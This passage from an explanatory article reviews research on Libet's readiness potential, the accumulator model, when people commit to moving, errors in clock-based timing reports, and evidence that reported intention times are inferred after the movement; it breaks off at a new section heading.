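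*Breathing is coupled with voluntary action and the cortical readiness potential* reported in 2020 that the size of the RP varied with the phase of the breath in 52 people. The analysis divided the four seconds before each button press by whether the participant was at the start, middle or end of breathing in or out, and averaged the EEG for each of these six phases. But people tend to press while breathing out, so the breathing-out phases contained more of the last moments before the press, when the RP is largest.

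Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, traced the reported link to this overlap. They sorted whole trials by the phase of breathing at the moment of the press, so that every group contained the same stretch of time before a movement. The link was no longer significant in the original data (p = 0.059) or in new data from 17 people (p = 0.270). They also compared trials in which the press came at the participant's usual phase with trials in which it did not. The data were 4.7 and 3.3 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is moderate evidence against a difference. Stronger evidence came from a simulation, in which the team constructed artificial data where breathing affected when people pressed but not the RP, and the original analysis still found a link.

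This is a common-cause pattern, as with the barometer, except that the shared factor is the time of the movement, to which both the RP and the breath are tied. *The respiratory phase causally modulates the readiness potential amplitude* reports that the RP changes when people breathe in, breathe out or hold their breath on instruction. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that deliberate breathing engages the same brain areas that prepare voluntary movements, so the result may not apply to natural breathing.

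### The accumulator model

In 2012 Schurger and colleagues proposed that the RP arises largely from aligning recordings to the moment of movement. They started from a type of model that psychologists use for perceptual decisions, in which someone judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and then responds. Libet's participants had no evidence to accumulate, because no moment to move was better or worse than another. Schurger and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism instead accumulated a weak constant push, reflecting the need to move at some point, and random fluctuations in brain activity.

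Let u be the accumulated activity. It starts each trial at 0, and in each short time step Δt it changes by

Δu = (I − k·u)·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

As soon as u reaches the threshold, the participant is committed to moving, and the movement follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Constant push towards moving, which the 2012 paper calls urgency and later papers the imperative | 0.11 |
| k | Leak, the rate at which accumulated activity drains away | 0.5 per second |
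| ξ | Random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1 | Varies |
| c | Size of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δt | Length of a time step | 0.001 s |
| Threshold | Level of u that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

The noise term contains the square root of Δt because random steps partly cancel out, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the elapsed time.

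Without noise, u would rise quickly and then level off at I/k = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. It would reach about 0.14 after two seconds and 0.20 after five, but never the threshold of 0.298. The noise makes u fluctuate around 0.22 with an SD of c/√(2k) = 0.1. Since the threshold is less than one SD above that level, a run of upward fluctuations usually carries u across it within seconds. If the threshold were twice as high, u would practically never reach it.

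Schurger and colleagues chose I, k and the threshold to match how long their participants waited before pressing a button, which was roughly 5 to 20 seconds. With these values, they simulated 1,000 trials and averaged the stretches before each threshold crossing, aligned to the crossing, as researchers do with the EEG. They reversed the sign of the average because the RP is negative, and the curve closely matched the recorded RP from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the button press (r² = 0.96). Nearby values of I, k and the threshold gave a worse match.

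The simulated ramp does not require an early decision. At the crossing, u is by definition at the threshold in every trial. A few milliseconds earlier, it must have been close to the threshold, because it changes only a little in so short a time. Further back, it could have been almost anywhere, so the trials differ more and their average is closer to the usual level. Forwards in time, the average therefore climbs more and more steeply to the threshold. Nothing in particular happens in any trial when the average starts to climb, and in many trials u has already made a similar climb and fallen back.

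Slow spontaneous fluctuations in neural activity could also explain why a similar build-up, lasting a second or two, comes before spontaneous walking in crayfish. These fluctuations occur in many nervous systems, and aligning them to the start of a movement would produce a similar curve in each.

Schurger and colleagues want to reserve the word "decision" for the commitment made when the threshold is crossed. They put it about 150 ms before the button press and about 100 ms before the muscle becomes active. They based that figure on two findings rather than on the model. The LRP was changing fastest at that point in their recordings, and earlier research had found that the pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles abruptly becomes more excitable at about the same time. Other studies had found that the LRP reaches a critical level only if the person moves. The model also fits well with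 the crossing 200 or 100 ms before the press, and it fits best at 100 ms. The model contributes the idea that the RP can start long before the decision, whatever the decision's exact time.

Placing the decision at −150 ms largely removes the gap that Libet found, because participants in the 2012 experiment reported their urge to move at −152 ms on average. Schurger and colleagues think this also resolves the puzzle of why Libet's participants would misplace their own decisions by several hundred milliseconds when they could date a touch on the skin to within about 50 ms. Schurger has since used a version of the model to account for W itself (Schurger 2018, *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*).

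### A test with interrupting clicks

If activity is always drifting towards and away from a threshold, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the person is not about to move. Schurger and colleagues tried to catch these moments by interrupting people. Sixteen volunteers first did 50 trials of Libet's task. Most then did 150 more in which a click might sound at a random time, and if it did, they had to press the button as fast as they could. Each trial ended with a click or a spontaneous press, whichever came first.

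The team predicted that people would respond fastest when u happened to be near the threshold, because it would have less far to go. They compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. At the electrode where that person's RP was largest, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fast responses. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, since they did not know when it would come.

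Participants who responded quickly to a click might have been about to move anyway, so the experimenters told everyone to say "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to press. They excluded those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. Fast and slow responses were spread evenly over the length of the trials, so the fast ones were not a result of people becoming readier as a trial went on.

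The test confirmed a prediction that does not follow from the traditional view of the RP as a fixed sequence of preparation before each movement. But Schurger and colleagues wrote that they had shown only that the RP could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does. The amount of negativity before a click shows how close a person is to moving, but a person may be close for several reasons.

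### Objections to the model

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, first object that nobody has measured the fluctuations. The fluctuations are a hidden variable in the model, and the data that support the model are averages over many trials.

Bogler and colleagues also argue that many summaries of the model overstate the role of the noise. When they ran it with the published values, the constant push had added an average of 0.7 by the time u reached the threshold, and the noise had added an average of zero. (The leak accounts for the difference between 0.7 and the threshold of 0.298.) In slow trials the noise had mostly held u back. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person who rattles it until it opens. More than half of the simulated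 trials crossed the threshold in the first five seconds, while the push was still raising u, so it is also wrong to say that activity in the model first settles near the threshold and then crosses it when a fluctuation occurs.

Both descriptions fit the same equation. The push supplies most of the input, but it is identical in every trial, so differences in when people move come only from the noise. In the 2012 version, the leak removes more than the push adds once u is above 0.22, so only an upward fluctuation can raise u from there to the threshold of 0.298. In Schurger's 2018 version, the threshold is below the level at which push and leak balance, so the push would carry u across it without any noise.

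For the question of when a decision is made, the most important objection is that a model without fluctuations during the trial fits about as well. In the linear ballistic accumulator, which psychologists Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote developed for perceptual decisions, a starting level and a rate of climb are drawn at random at the beginning of each trial. Activity then rises in a straight line to the threshold. This model also produces a realistic spread of waiting times and, after scaling, a curve like the RP. It predicts the result of the click test as well, since activity that has climbed further is closer to the threshold when the click comes. Bogler and colleagues call it an early-decision model, because the time of the movement is fixed as soon as the trial starts.

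Even if they are right about the mechanism, that does not rescue premise 1. In the ballistic model, the time of the movement is settled seconds before the RP starts, so the onset of the average curve does not mark the time of a decision there either. It is also doubtful that settling the time amounts to deciding. When someone turns on a bath tap and leaves, the flow rate settles what time the bath will overflow, but nobody has decided on that time.

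Other evidence suggests that the RP is more closely tied to self-initiated movement than the fluctuation account implies. If RPs are ordinary fluctuations that alignment picks out, similar events should be common when people do not move. In 2020, Eoin Travers and three colleagues, including Schurger (as Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* points out), tested this by searching existing EEG recordings for stretches that resembled the average RP. They found many, but these were no more common in periods that ended in a voluntary movement than in periods when participants were not allowed to move. Stretches that matched the RP's shape over time did not match its distribution over the scalp, and vice versa. The search also found RP-like events in artificial noise. The team concluded that the events were false positives and that genuine RPs occur only just before self-initiated actions.

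This counts against the idea that complete RPs happen all the time. It is weaker evidence against the accumulator model, in which each trial takes a jagged path to the threshold and the smooth ramp appears only after averaging. A search that uses the smooth ramp as its template could therefore miss the fluctuations the model describes.

In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) instead measured how much the EEG varied from trial to trial. Participants waited for a target to appear in a perceptual task. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped only when told to. The EEG varied less as a self-initiated skip approached, which the researchers took to suggest that a consistent process of preparation precedes such actions. The accumulator could reproduce this only if they also assumed that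 its input noise falls before a self-initiated action. That assumption may be true, but the 2012 model does not include it, and something would have to cause the fall in noise.

Researchers also disagree about whether the RP reflects expectation. In *The Readiness Potential reflects planning-based expectation, not uncertainty*, Travers, Friedemann and Haggard (2020) conclude that it reflects expectation and not uncertainty about when to act. If so, the early RP could be part of a distal intention to move soon, since Libet's participants had agreed before each trial to move at some point during it. The RP was also absent before deliberate choices in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, which is another reason not to treat it as a general sign of deciding.

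Researchers still dispute whether the early RP reflects random fluctuations, a steady build-up of preparation or a mixture of the two. Bogler and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the decision comes early or late. Recordings from inside the brain that tracked the build-up in single trials could help, because random fluctuations would produce jagged paths that often turn back, while a steady, ballistic process would climb smoothly at a rate that varied between trials.

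### When people become committed to moving

Researchers can also investigate the time of commitment without a model of the RP. If a decision were already present when the RP begins, it should be possible to tell early on whether a movement is coming. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people pictures of landscapes. In some trials participants pressed a key to make the picture disappear, and in others the computer removed it after a similar delay. The researchers then used classifiers on the EEG to distinguish the two kinds of trial. The average signal began to build up nearly a second before key presses, but the classifiers could reliably distinguish the trials only in about the last 100 ms.

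The comparison avoids a weakness of back-averaging, because it includes periods of waiting that did not end in a movement. Reviewers raised three main objections:

- With 15 participants, the study may have missed weak early differences. Accuracy was slightly above chance at earlier times, though not significantly.
- Each classification used the preceding half second of EEG, so the success at −100 ms could partly depend on activity from as early as −600 ms.
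- The two conditions differed in whether people moved, and not simply in whether they intended to, so the result concerns movement.

The objection about the half-second windows is weaker than it looks. A window that ended at −200 ms contained most of the same early activity and was not enough, so the decisive information must have been in the latest part. The worry about weak early differences is harder to dismiss, but an early difference would not refute a late decision, since activity in the accumulator is also higher than usual before it crosses the threshold.

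A second way to find the point of commitment is to see how late people can still stop. Libet's veto test could not show this, because the participants knew in advance that they would not move. In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements*, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had people play a game against a computer. Participants pressed a foot pedal at a time of their choosing while a light was green. The computer monitored their EEG and turned the light red when it detected signs of an RP, after which participants had to avoid pressing. They could still keep the movement from starting if the light turned red more than about 200 ms before movement onset, but not if it turned red later.

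So the start of the RP does not make a movement inevitable. Whether this also shows that no decision has been made depends on what counts as a decision. People can change their minds after deciding, so a defender of Libet could say that participants had decided to press and then reversed the decision. Even the threshold crossing in the accumulator model is not final. Schurger and colleagues compare it to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes, when someone could still remove a later one. But if people can abandon a "decision" as soon as a light changes colour, it is harder to distinguish from an urge or a state of preparation, and the argument from timing needs more than an urge or preparation.

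In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues also use the 200 ms limit against Libet's idea of a conscious veto. They argue that people become aware of wanting to move at about −200 ms, just when it becomes too late to stop. But participants in the game had to see a red light and react to it, which takes time. The limit is the latest moment at which an outside signal can stop a movement. Someone who changes their mind without a signal may be able to stop later.

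Mele argues from reaction times that people do not form the intention to move as early as −550 ms. When participants have agreed to move at a go signal, their muscles become active about 230 ms after it. In that time they have to detect the signal and, if responding involves an intention to move now, form that intention, so the step from intention to muscle activity must take less than 230 ms. If Libet's participants formed their intention at −550 ms, the same step would have taken them more than twice as long, although their movement was also simple and well practised.

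The step from intention to movement might be somewhat slower in Libet's task because his participants, unlike people awaiting a go signal, were not under pressure to respond quickly. But there is no obvious reason why a person who has a proximal intention should wait an extra 300 ms before acting on it. The comparison does assume that people form an intention after the go signal. If they instead carry out an earlier intention to press whenever the signal comes, the 230 ms does not measure the time from a new intention to a movement.

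These findings come from different methods, each with its own weakness, but they place commitment in roughly the last 100 to 250 ms before the movement. The average W falls in the same period, both in Libet's data and in the pooled studies. If the decision is also made in this period, the average times do not show whether it comes before awareness, and an error of 50 or 100 ms in W is enough to reverse the order.

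## Errors in reading a clock to time a thought

People reading a moving clock are commonly off by 50 or 100 ms, which is only one or two of the sixty "seconds" on Libet's dial. Astronomers had the same problem nearly two centuries before Libet, when they timed stars crossing a line in the telescope while listening to a clock. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, lost his job because his times disagreed with those of the Astronomer Royal. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that each observer is off by a characteristic amount, whatever their training.

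The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt studied these errors in an experiment. Observers watched a moving pointer and said where it had been when something else happened, such as a sound. The pointer was at first a pendulum and later usually a clock hand, as Lush and Dienes (2019) note in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*. Wundt called this the complication experiment because he thought a sound combines, or "complicates", with other mental processes before the observer judges when it came.

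*Decoding time from space* collects the early results. Observers tended to place a sound too early when the pointer moved slowly and too late when it moved fast. Practice increased the late errors. Geiger also found that observers placed sounds too late when the pointer was on the right of the dial, moving down, and too early when it was on the left, moving up. This error should largely cancel out in Libet's experiment if participants' movements fell all around the dial, but an error in the same direction on every trial would remain however many trials there were.

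### The parts of a clock report

A simple formula separates the main sources of constant error:

reported time = time of awareness + time to shift attention to the dot − visual delay of the dot

Suppose a participant becomes aware of wanting to move at −150 ms. They take 70 ms to shift their attention from the thought to the dot, so they note the dot's position at −80 ms. If the brain takes 120 ms to process what the eye receives, the position they see at −80 ms is the one the dot occupied at −200 ms, so they report −200 ms.

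A slow shift of attention therefore makes W too late, and a long visual delay makes it too early. W is accurate only if the two happen to be equal. Neither has a fixed value, and several known effects change them:

- **Prior entry.** People perceive an event sooner if they are attending to it. Someone who concentrates on the urge sees the neglected dot with a longer delay and dates the urge too early. Someone who concentrates on the dot sees it with a shorter delay and dates the urge too late.
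- **The flash-lag effect.** When a light flashes exactly beside a moving object, people see the flash behind the object. One explanation is that the visual system processes a moving object faster because the motion has already stimulated the cells along its path. If so, the dot's visual delay is short, which makes W later. Most of these experiments used flashes, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to a thought.
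- **Representational momentum.** People remember a moving object as having been further along its path than it was. This error arises in memory, so the formula has no term for it, but it also makes W later.

Prior entry may have affected W and M differently in Libet's experiment. Some participants told Libet and colleagues that they were "watching for" the urge in the W series but did not watch for the movement in the M series. The extra attention could have made W earlier relative to M, accounting for part of the 118 ms between them.

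The formula also treats awareness as a single moment, although an urge may last long enough for people to time either its start or its end. Libet and colleagues considered whether people can accurately time only the end of an urge. They replied that they had asked people to report when the urge first appeared, and that in experiments on touch and other senses, people perceived the start of a sensation with the same delay however long it lasted. But a sensation caused by a stimulus has a definite start, and an urge may not.

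### What Libet's correction assumes

Libet used the skin pulses to estimate the clock error. Participants reported the pulses 47 ms too early on average, about one "second" on the dial. He assumed that they also reported the time of wanting to move (W) too early by the same amount, so he adjusted W from about 200 to 150 ms before movement.

Applying the formula to both kinds of report shows what this requires:

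W = awareness + shift from the thought − visual delay

S = touch delay + shift from the touch − visual delay

The touch delay is the time between the pulse and the person's awareness of it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the visual delay, and rearranging gives:

awareness = W − S + touch delay − (shift from the thought − shift from the touch)

Libet took the average time at which people reported feeling the urge to move (W, −200 ms) and subtracted their average error in timing a touch to the skin (S, −50 ms), which gives −150 ms. This correction is right only if people become aware of the touch at once and their attention moves to the clock's dot equally fast from a touch and from a thought.

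The first assumption is hard to accept, because a nerve signal has to travel from the hand to the brain before anyone can feel a touch. If a touch takes 100 ms to reach awareness, participants felt it at +100 ms but reported it at −50 ms, so their error was 150 ms, not 50 ms. Correcting for this error puts awareness of wanting to move at −50 ms.

People were probably also slow to notice Libet's pulses, which were barely strong enough to feel and came at unpredictable times. In clock experiments with sounds, people give earlier times for loud sounds than for soft ones, and they give an earlier time for a tone when a warning comes shortly before it.

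Libet believed that a touch needs about half a second of brain activity to become conscious. With a touch delay of 500 ms, the formula would put awareness of wanting to move 350 ms after the movement. His earlier hypothesis of backwards referral avoids this result by proposing that people become conscious of a touch late but experience it as having happened when the skin was touched. On this view, the clock measures when an experience seems to happen, which may not be when it does happen, and W could be shifted in the same way.

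Many researchers rejected the hypothesis, and Gomes argued that the half second was itself a mistake. He imagined a nerve that needs 200 ms of electrical pulses before it responds and then makes a muscle contract 50 ms later. If an experimenter applies pulses for 500 ms, the contraction starts 250 ms after the first pulse, but the signal takes only 50 ms of that to arrive. Libet's half second may similarly be mostly the time that artificial stimulation needs to have any effect, so the delay of an ordinary touch could be far shorter.

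The assumption that attention shifts to the clock as quickly from a thought as from a touch is also doubtful. In one experiment described in *Decoding time from space*, participants turned their attention to one of ten clocks and reported its reading. They reported earlier times when a cue appeared at the clock than when a symbol at the centre of the screen indicated which clock to read. The speed of the shift therefore depends on what prompts it. A touch is a sudden external event and a thought is not, so there is no reason to expect equal speeds. If attention takes 50 ms longer to shift from a thought than from a touch, awareness came 50 ms earlier than the correction implies.

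Libet's participants also differed widely around the average of −47 ms. One had session averages between −120 and −217 ms, while another dated the pulses too late in every session, by 45 to 135 ms, so the correction makes his W earlier. When the onset of the RP is calculated from the area under the curve, his corrected W came before it in two sessions, by 65 and 33 ms. When the experimenters judged the onset by eye, the RP still came first in both sessions, but by only 40 and 35 ms. The uncorrected W came after the RP onset in all of Libet's series.

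### The correction in the 2018 replication

In the only full replication of Libet's experiment, the correction has the opposite sign. Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet's experiment replication*. Eight participants came to seven sessions about a week apart, the first for training. They watched a dot circle at the same speed as Libet's, clicked a mouse whenever they felt like it, and reported W or M. In other series, they reported when they had felt a pulse on the wrist.

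As Triggiani and colleagues summarise the results, the replication's W came 105 ms later than Libet's, M 117 ms later and S 193 ms later. That puts W at about −100 ms, M at about +30 ms and S at about +145 ms. Because these participants dated the touch too late, subtracting the error moves W from −100 to −245 ms. The correction is meant to remove errors in reading the clock, so it should bring the two laboratories' results closer together. With it, the replication's W goes from 105 ms later than Libet's to about 90 ms earlier, a gap almost as large.

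Subtracting S from M also gives an implausible result, because it puts the awareness of having moved at about −115 ms, before the muscle was active. Libet thought that M might track the brain's outgoing command, which he linked to the last component of the RP, but that component begins only about 50 ms before muscle activity. If a touch takes 100 ms to reach awareness, the corrected M becomes −15 ms, which is more plausible. This is another reason to doubt that touches reach awareness without delay.

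Dominik's team attributed the later times to training, which was thorough in Libet's laboratory. Libet's participants began each of their first four regular sessions with 25 practice pulses, and the experimenter told them the true times after every five. After each S series, they were also told roughly how accurate they had been. Such feedback is impossible for W, because no one knows the true time of an urge.

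If training explains the difference, it changed S by 193 ms but W and M by only 105 and 117 ms. Subtracting all of S from W then assumes that what participants learn about timing touches carries over fully to timing thoughts, but these figures suggest that a little more than half of it does. The replication also differed from Libet's experiment in other ways, and because it had eight participants and Libet's had five, individual differences could account for some of the gap.

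### Clock settings, report order and instructions

Libet did not explain why he had the dot on his clock take 2.56 seconds to go round, or why he chose the dial markings he used. Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2022) tested whether such choices matter in *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*. Their 25 participants pressed a key when they felt like it and reported when they had first felt the urge, using clocks that differed in one feature at a time.

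W was later on a clock that took 1.28 seconds per revolution than on one that took 2.56 or 5.12 seconds, a large difference of about one standard deviation. W was earliest when the dial had a mark only every 30 minutes, and later when the dial was blank or had a mark every five minutes, a pattern with no obvious explanation. The length of the hand and the size of the dial made no significant difference. The pandemic stopped the study before it reached its planned 40 participants, so it could have missed small effects.

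The effect of clock speed suggests that part of the error is a fixed distance on the dial rather than a fixed time. Someone who always places an event one sixtieth of the dial too far back is wrong by 21 ms on the fast clock, 43 ms on the standard one and 85 ms on the slow one. Their reports would become later as the clock sped up, as W did. In 2008, Danquah and two co-authors found that reports of skin pulses also became later, and more accurate, on faster clocks. A fixed distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Wundt's observers went from too early to too late as the pointer sped up.

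The order of the tasks also affects W. In Libet's sessions, W averaged −240 ms when participants had already done an M series that day and −191 ms when they had not. M and S changed by only 12 ms each. The effect was statistically weak (p = 0.076), but Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Libet's experiment* that untrained people tend to give the same time for W as for M, and that W comes before M only in people who have reported M first. *The Libet Study* repeated the comparison with 23 participants and found the same.

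If that were the full explanation, W would not measure a separate experience. People would report the movement when asked about the urge, unless practice with M had taught them that the experimenters wanted a different answer. Bredikhin, Germanova and colleagues also saw this pattern at first, in a conference poster on 37 people, *Consciously perceived timing of "the first urge to move" does not relate*. Their later paper, *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move* (2023), confirmed that W is earlier after practice with M, but found that people without this practice also gave W and M different times. Subtracting S cannot remove this order effect, because the order barely changes reports of touches.

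Differences in wording have smaller effects. In the studies that Braun and colleagues pooled, asking about an "urge" rather than an "intention" lengthened the interval between W and M by 28 ms. The interval between W and the movement was 14 ms longer when participants timed their finger movement rather than the button press.

Researchers also differ over whether time zero is the first muscle activity or the button press, which comes about 60 ms later on average (41 to 76 ms across studies). This choice matters when comparing W from one laboratory with a brain event from another, but it does not affect the gap between the RP and W within a study, because both times shift together.

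### How accurate the clock is

People are fairly good at timing external events on the clock. In one study, participants' average errors in timing sounds ranged from 40 ms too early to 33 ms too late. In 2007, Pockett and Miller varied seven features of the procedure, including the size, speed and brightness of the spot and whether people followed it with their eyes. Only one feature, whether participants reported the start or the end of the movement, affected the time they gave for it. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* cites this robustness in the method's favour, but points out that all such checks concern external events.

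Across most of the clocks that Ivanof and colleagues tried, people who gave an early W on one also tended to give an early W on another. The exception was the fast clock, which they advise researchers to avoid. This consistency suggests that reports reflect something stable about each person, which could be the timing of their urges or their way of reading the clock. It does not show that W is correct, since someone whose reports are always 100 ms late would also be consistent.

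Clock readings that are accurate in one laboratory may not be accurate in another. Experimenters know when a sound actually occurred, so they can measure the error in people's reports of it. Across studies, the average error ranges from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late, a spread of about 260 ms.

Reports of single events are much noisier than averages. In the study of sounds, one person's reports varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging 40 trials reduces this random error to about 18 ms, so it has little effect on an average W, but it can place an individual reported decision after the action. The same study found that 10 to 15 per cent of reported decision times came after the key press, and *Decoding time from space* takes this as clear evidence that people cannot time their decisions accurately. But if people decided 130 ms before each press and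 read the clock with a random error of 111 ms, about 12 per cent of their reports would fall after the press even with no constant error.

Comparing W between two conditions removes any error that is the same in both. But changing the task may also change what people attend to. For example, a second event that occurs in only one condition may draw attention away from the urge or the dot, and W could then shift even if the urge came at the same time.

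### Which gaps the errors could close

Most of the known errors are between about 10 and 200 ms, less than the gap between RP onset and W in both Libet's data (about 340 ms) and the pooled studies (nearly 480 ms). The table shows when awareness occurs under different assumptions, and compares this with Libet's RP onset at −535 ms and with a commitment to move that comes about 100 ms before the muscle becomes active (150 ms before a button press). The rows for the replication also use Libet's RP onset, so only the clock reports differ.

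| Clock reports and correction | Awareness | Compared with RP onset | Compared with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet's W, uncorrected | −200 ms | 335 ms later | 100 ms earlier |
| Libet's W, his correction | −150 ms | 385 ms later | 50 ms earlier |
| Libet's W, touch delay of 100 ms | −50 ms | 485 ms later | 50 ms later |
| 2018 W, uncorrected | −100 ms | 435 ms later | Same time |
| 2018 W, Libet's correction | −245 ms | 290 ms later | 145 ms earlier |
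| 2018 W, touch delay of 100 ms | −145 ms | 390 ms later | 45 ms earlier |

In every row, awareness comes at least 290 ms after the start of the RP. Dennett's suggestion that people misdate their decisions would require the clock alone to have produced Libet's gap. For that to happen, people would have to take about 380 ms longer to shift attention to the dot from a thought than from a touch, or about 480 ms longer if a touch takes 100 ms to reach awareness. No one has measured how fast attention shifts from a thought, so a difference this large can't be ruled out, but it is far larger than any clock error researchers have found.

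The order is less certain in individual studies with a small gap. Braun and colleagues estimated that the true gap could be as short as 116 ms in some comparable studies. An error as large as the difference between Libet's W and the replication's would remove most of that gap.

In the last column, awareness falls anywhere from 145 ms before the commitment to 50 ms after it, depending on the assumptions, and the time of the commitment is itself uncertain by 50 ms or more. To tell which came first, researchers would need to know, to within a few tens of milliseconds, both the touch delay and how much longer attention takes to move away from a thought than from a touch. They can estimate the touch delay from experiments with stimuli, but to estimate the difference in attention they would need to know when a thought occurred, which is what the clock was supposed to measure.

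## Reported intention times inferred after the movement

Prior entry, visual delay and similar errors distort a clock reading that a participant takes when the intention occurs. But if W is a reconstruction, the participant took no such reading and inferred after moving that the intention came slightly before the movement.

Two critics, Ringo and Vanderwolf, suggested in 1985 that this is where W comes from, as Triggiani and colleagues recount. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is:

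W = perceived time of the movement − assumed gap

The assumed gap is the time the participant thinks normally passes between wanting to move and moving. The formula does not depend on when the urge occurred, or on whether there was one.

Brass, Furstenberg and Mele point out in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* that if W dates the conscious intention, only what happened before that moment should affect it. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis by changing only what follows the movement. If W shifts, participants did not simply read off the time of their intention.

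### False signals of when the movement happened

In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act*, Banks and Isham (2009) had people press a button with no click they could feel, so they relied on a beep to know when they had pressed it. The beep came 5 to 60 ms after the press. The longer the delay, the later the reported intention time (W), and at every delay except 5 ms, W came after the muscles had started the movement. A constant error in reading the clock could make W too late, but it could not make W shift with the beep's delay.

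In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video. When the video lagged by 120 ms, W was 44 ms later than without the lag. Banks and Isham concluded that people's reports of when they decided are "largely inferred from the apparent time of response".

Rigoni, Brass and Sartori (2010), in *Post-action determinants of the reported time of conscious intentions*, repeated the beep experiment while recording the EEG. Sixteen students pressed the space bar with their hand out of sight. The experimenters told them that each press produced an immediate beep, but the beep came 5, 20, 40 or 60 ms later, in random order. None of the students said afterwards that they had noticed a mismatch. One student's reports were too erratic to use. For the other 15, W averaged 127, 111, 102 and 101 ms before the press at the four delays. The muscles became active about 99 ms before the press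 at every delay, so the beep's delay changed the reported time without changing the movement.

The beep also produced a negative wave in the EEG 260 to 300 ms later, which the team attributes to a system that compares the expected effects of an action with the actual ones. The wave was larger after longer delays, and a larger wave went with a later W. After the team controlled for the wave's size, the delay no longer predicted W. This would be expected if the delay affects W through the comparison, which would mean that W is not settled until at least a quarter of a second after the movement. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however, because the wave's size explained only 10 per cent of the variation in W, and the analysis treated the four averages from each student as independent observations.

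### How much of W is inference

In Rigoni and colleagues' data, each extra 10 ms of delay between the key press and the beep shifted W, the reported time of the intention to move, by about 5 ms. One explanation is that participants inferred W entirely from the movement, but timed the movement partly by the beep and partly by the feel of the key, which was not delayed. Another is that they timed the movement by the beep alone, but based W only about half on that inference and half on when they felt the urge to move. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how far the same delay shifts the reported time of the movement.

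*Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions from their consequences* (Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar, 2017) reports two experiments that allow this comparison. In both, students pressed the space bar and heard a tone either immediately or 500 ms later, then did 20 trials without a tone. One group of 56 reported when they had pressed the bar, and another group of 49 reported when they had decided to press it.

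| Tone | Reported time of the press | Reported time of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 ms | −24 ms |
| Immediately after the press | −11 ms | −11 ms |
| 500 ms after the press | +81 ms | +28 ms |

With the late tone, the average reported time of the decision was after the actual press. Delaying the tone moved the reported press by 92 ms and the reported decision by 39 ms. If people had inferred the time of their decision entirely from the press, by assuming a fixed gap between them, both reports should have moved equally far. The reported decision moved only 43 per cent as far, so on this simple model a little under half of the report was inference. This estimate is rough, because different people gave the two kinds of report and the margin of error runs from about 20 to 65 per cent. It could also be too low, because people who assume that decisions come before actions may hesitate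 to place a decision well after the press, even if they are only guessing.

The reports also changed with practice. In the first ten trials with a late tone, people placed their decision well after the press, but by the last ten they placed it at about the moment of the press. When the tone was immediate, the reported decision moved from about the moment of the press to clearly before it. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. Matute and colleagues think the participants learned that the tone was a poor guide to the press, and how much time to subtract. If so, people learn the assumed gap from experience, which may be one reason why W differs between trained and untrained participants.

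A beep can affect W through memory as well as through reasoning. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that participants may remember where the dot was when they heard the beep and place the decision before that point, deliberately or automatically. Participants would still be reconstructing the time of the decision, but from the beep rather than the movement.

An inferred time may also affect later judgements. In *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, people made decisions and rated how difficult they were. A delayed tone shifted W without affecting how quickly people responded. Participants rated decisions as more difficult when there was a tone, but only if they had to report W. One interpretation is that people used when they thought they had decided as a clue to how hard the decision had been.

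### Stimulating the brain after the movement

The beep experiments gave people misleading information, so a change in W might show only that they made a reasonable guess from it. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007) interfered with the brain directly in *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*. They applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, to the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region researchers associate with intentions to move. The pulse came either as the participant moved or 200 ms afterwards. In the comparison trials, the coil pointed away from the head.

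The pulse made W 9 ms earlier when it came with the movement and 16 ms earlier when it came 200 ms after it. A pulse that arrives after a movement cannot have changed the intention that led to that movement, so some of the brain activity that determines W must come after the movement. The effect disappeared when the pulse came 500 ms or more after the movement, when it was applied to the primary motor cortex instead, and when participants moved in response to a touch that gradually became stronger. These controls make it unlikely that the pulse simply disturbed people's memory or their reading of the clock.

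However, the result does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people subtract a fixed gap from the perceived time of the movement. The pulse made the reported time of the movement (M) later, by 14 and 9 ms, so W should have become later too, but it became earlier.

Lau and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the brain combines several noisy cues. Lush and Dienes describe this kind of process as weighting each cue by its precision, so a vague cue has little influence on the final estimate. A person may have only a vague sense of when they intended to move and when they moved, and each estimate may pull the other towards it. If the pulse weakened this pull, the two times would move apart, as they did. On this account, W starts from some signal of the intention, and the movement biases W. In a later experiment with a brain implant, removing the movement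 altogether also changed the reported time of intention.

### Decisions that people claim but did not make

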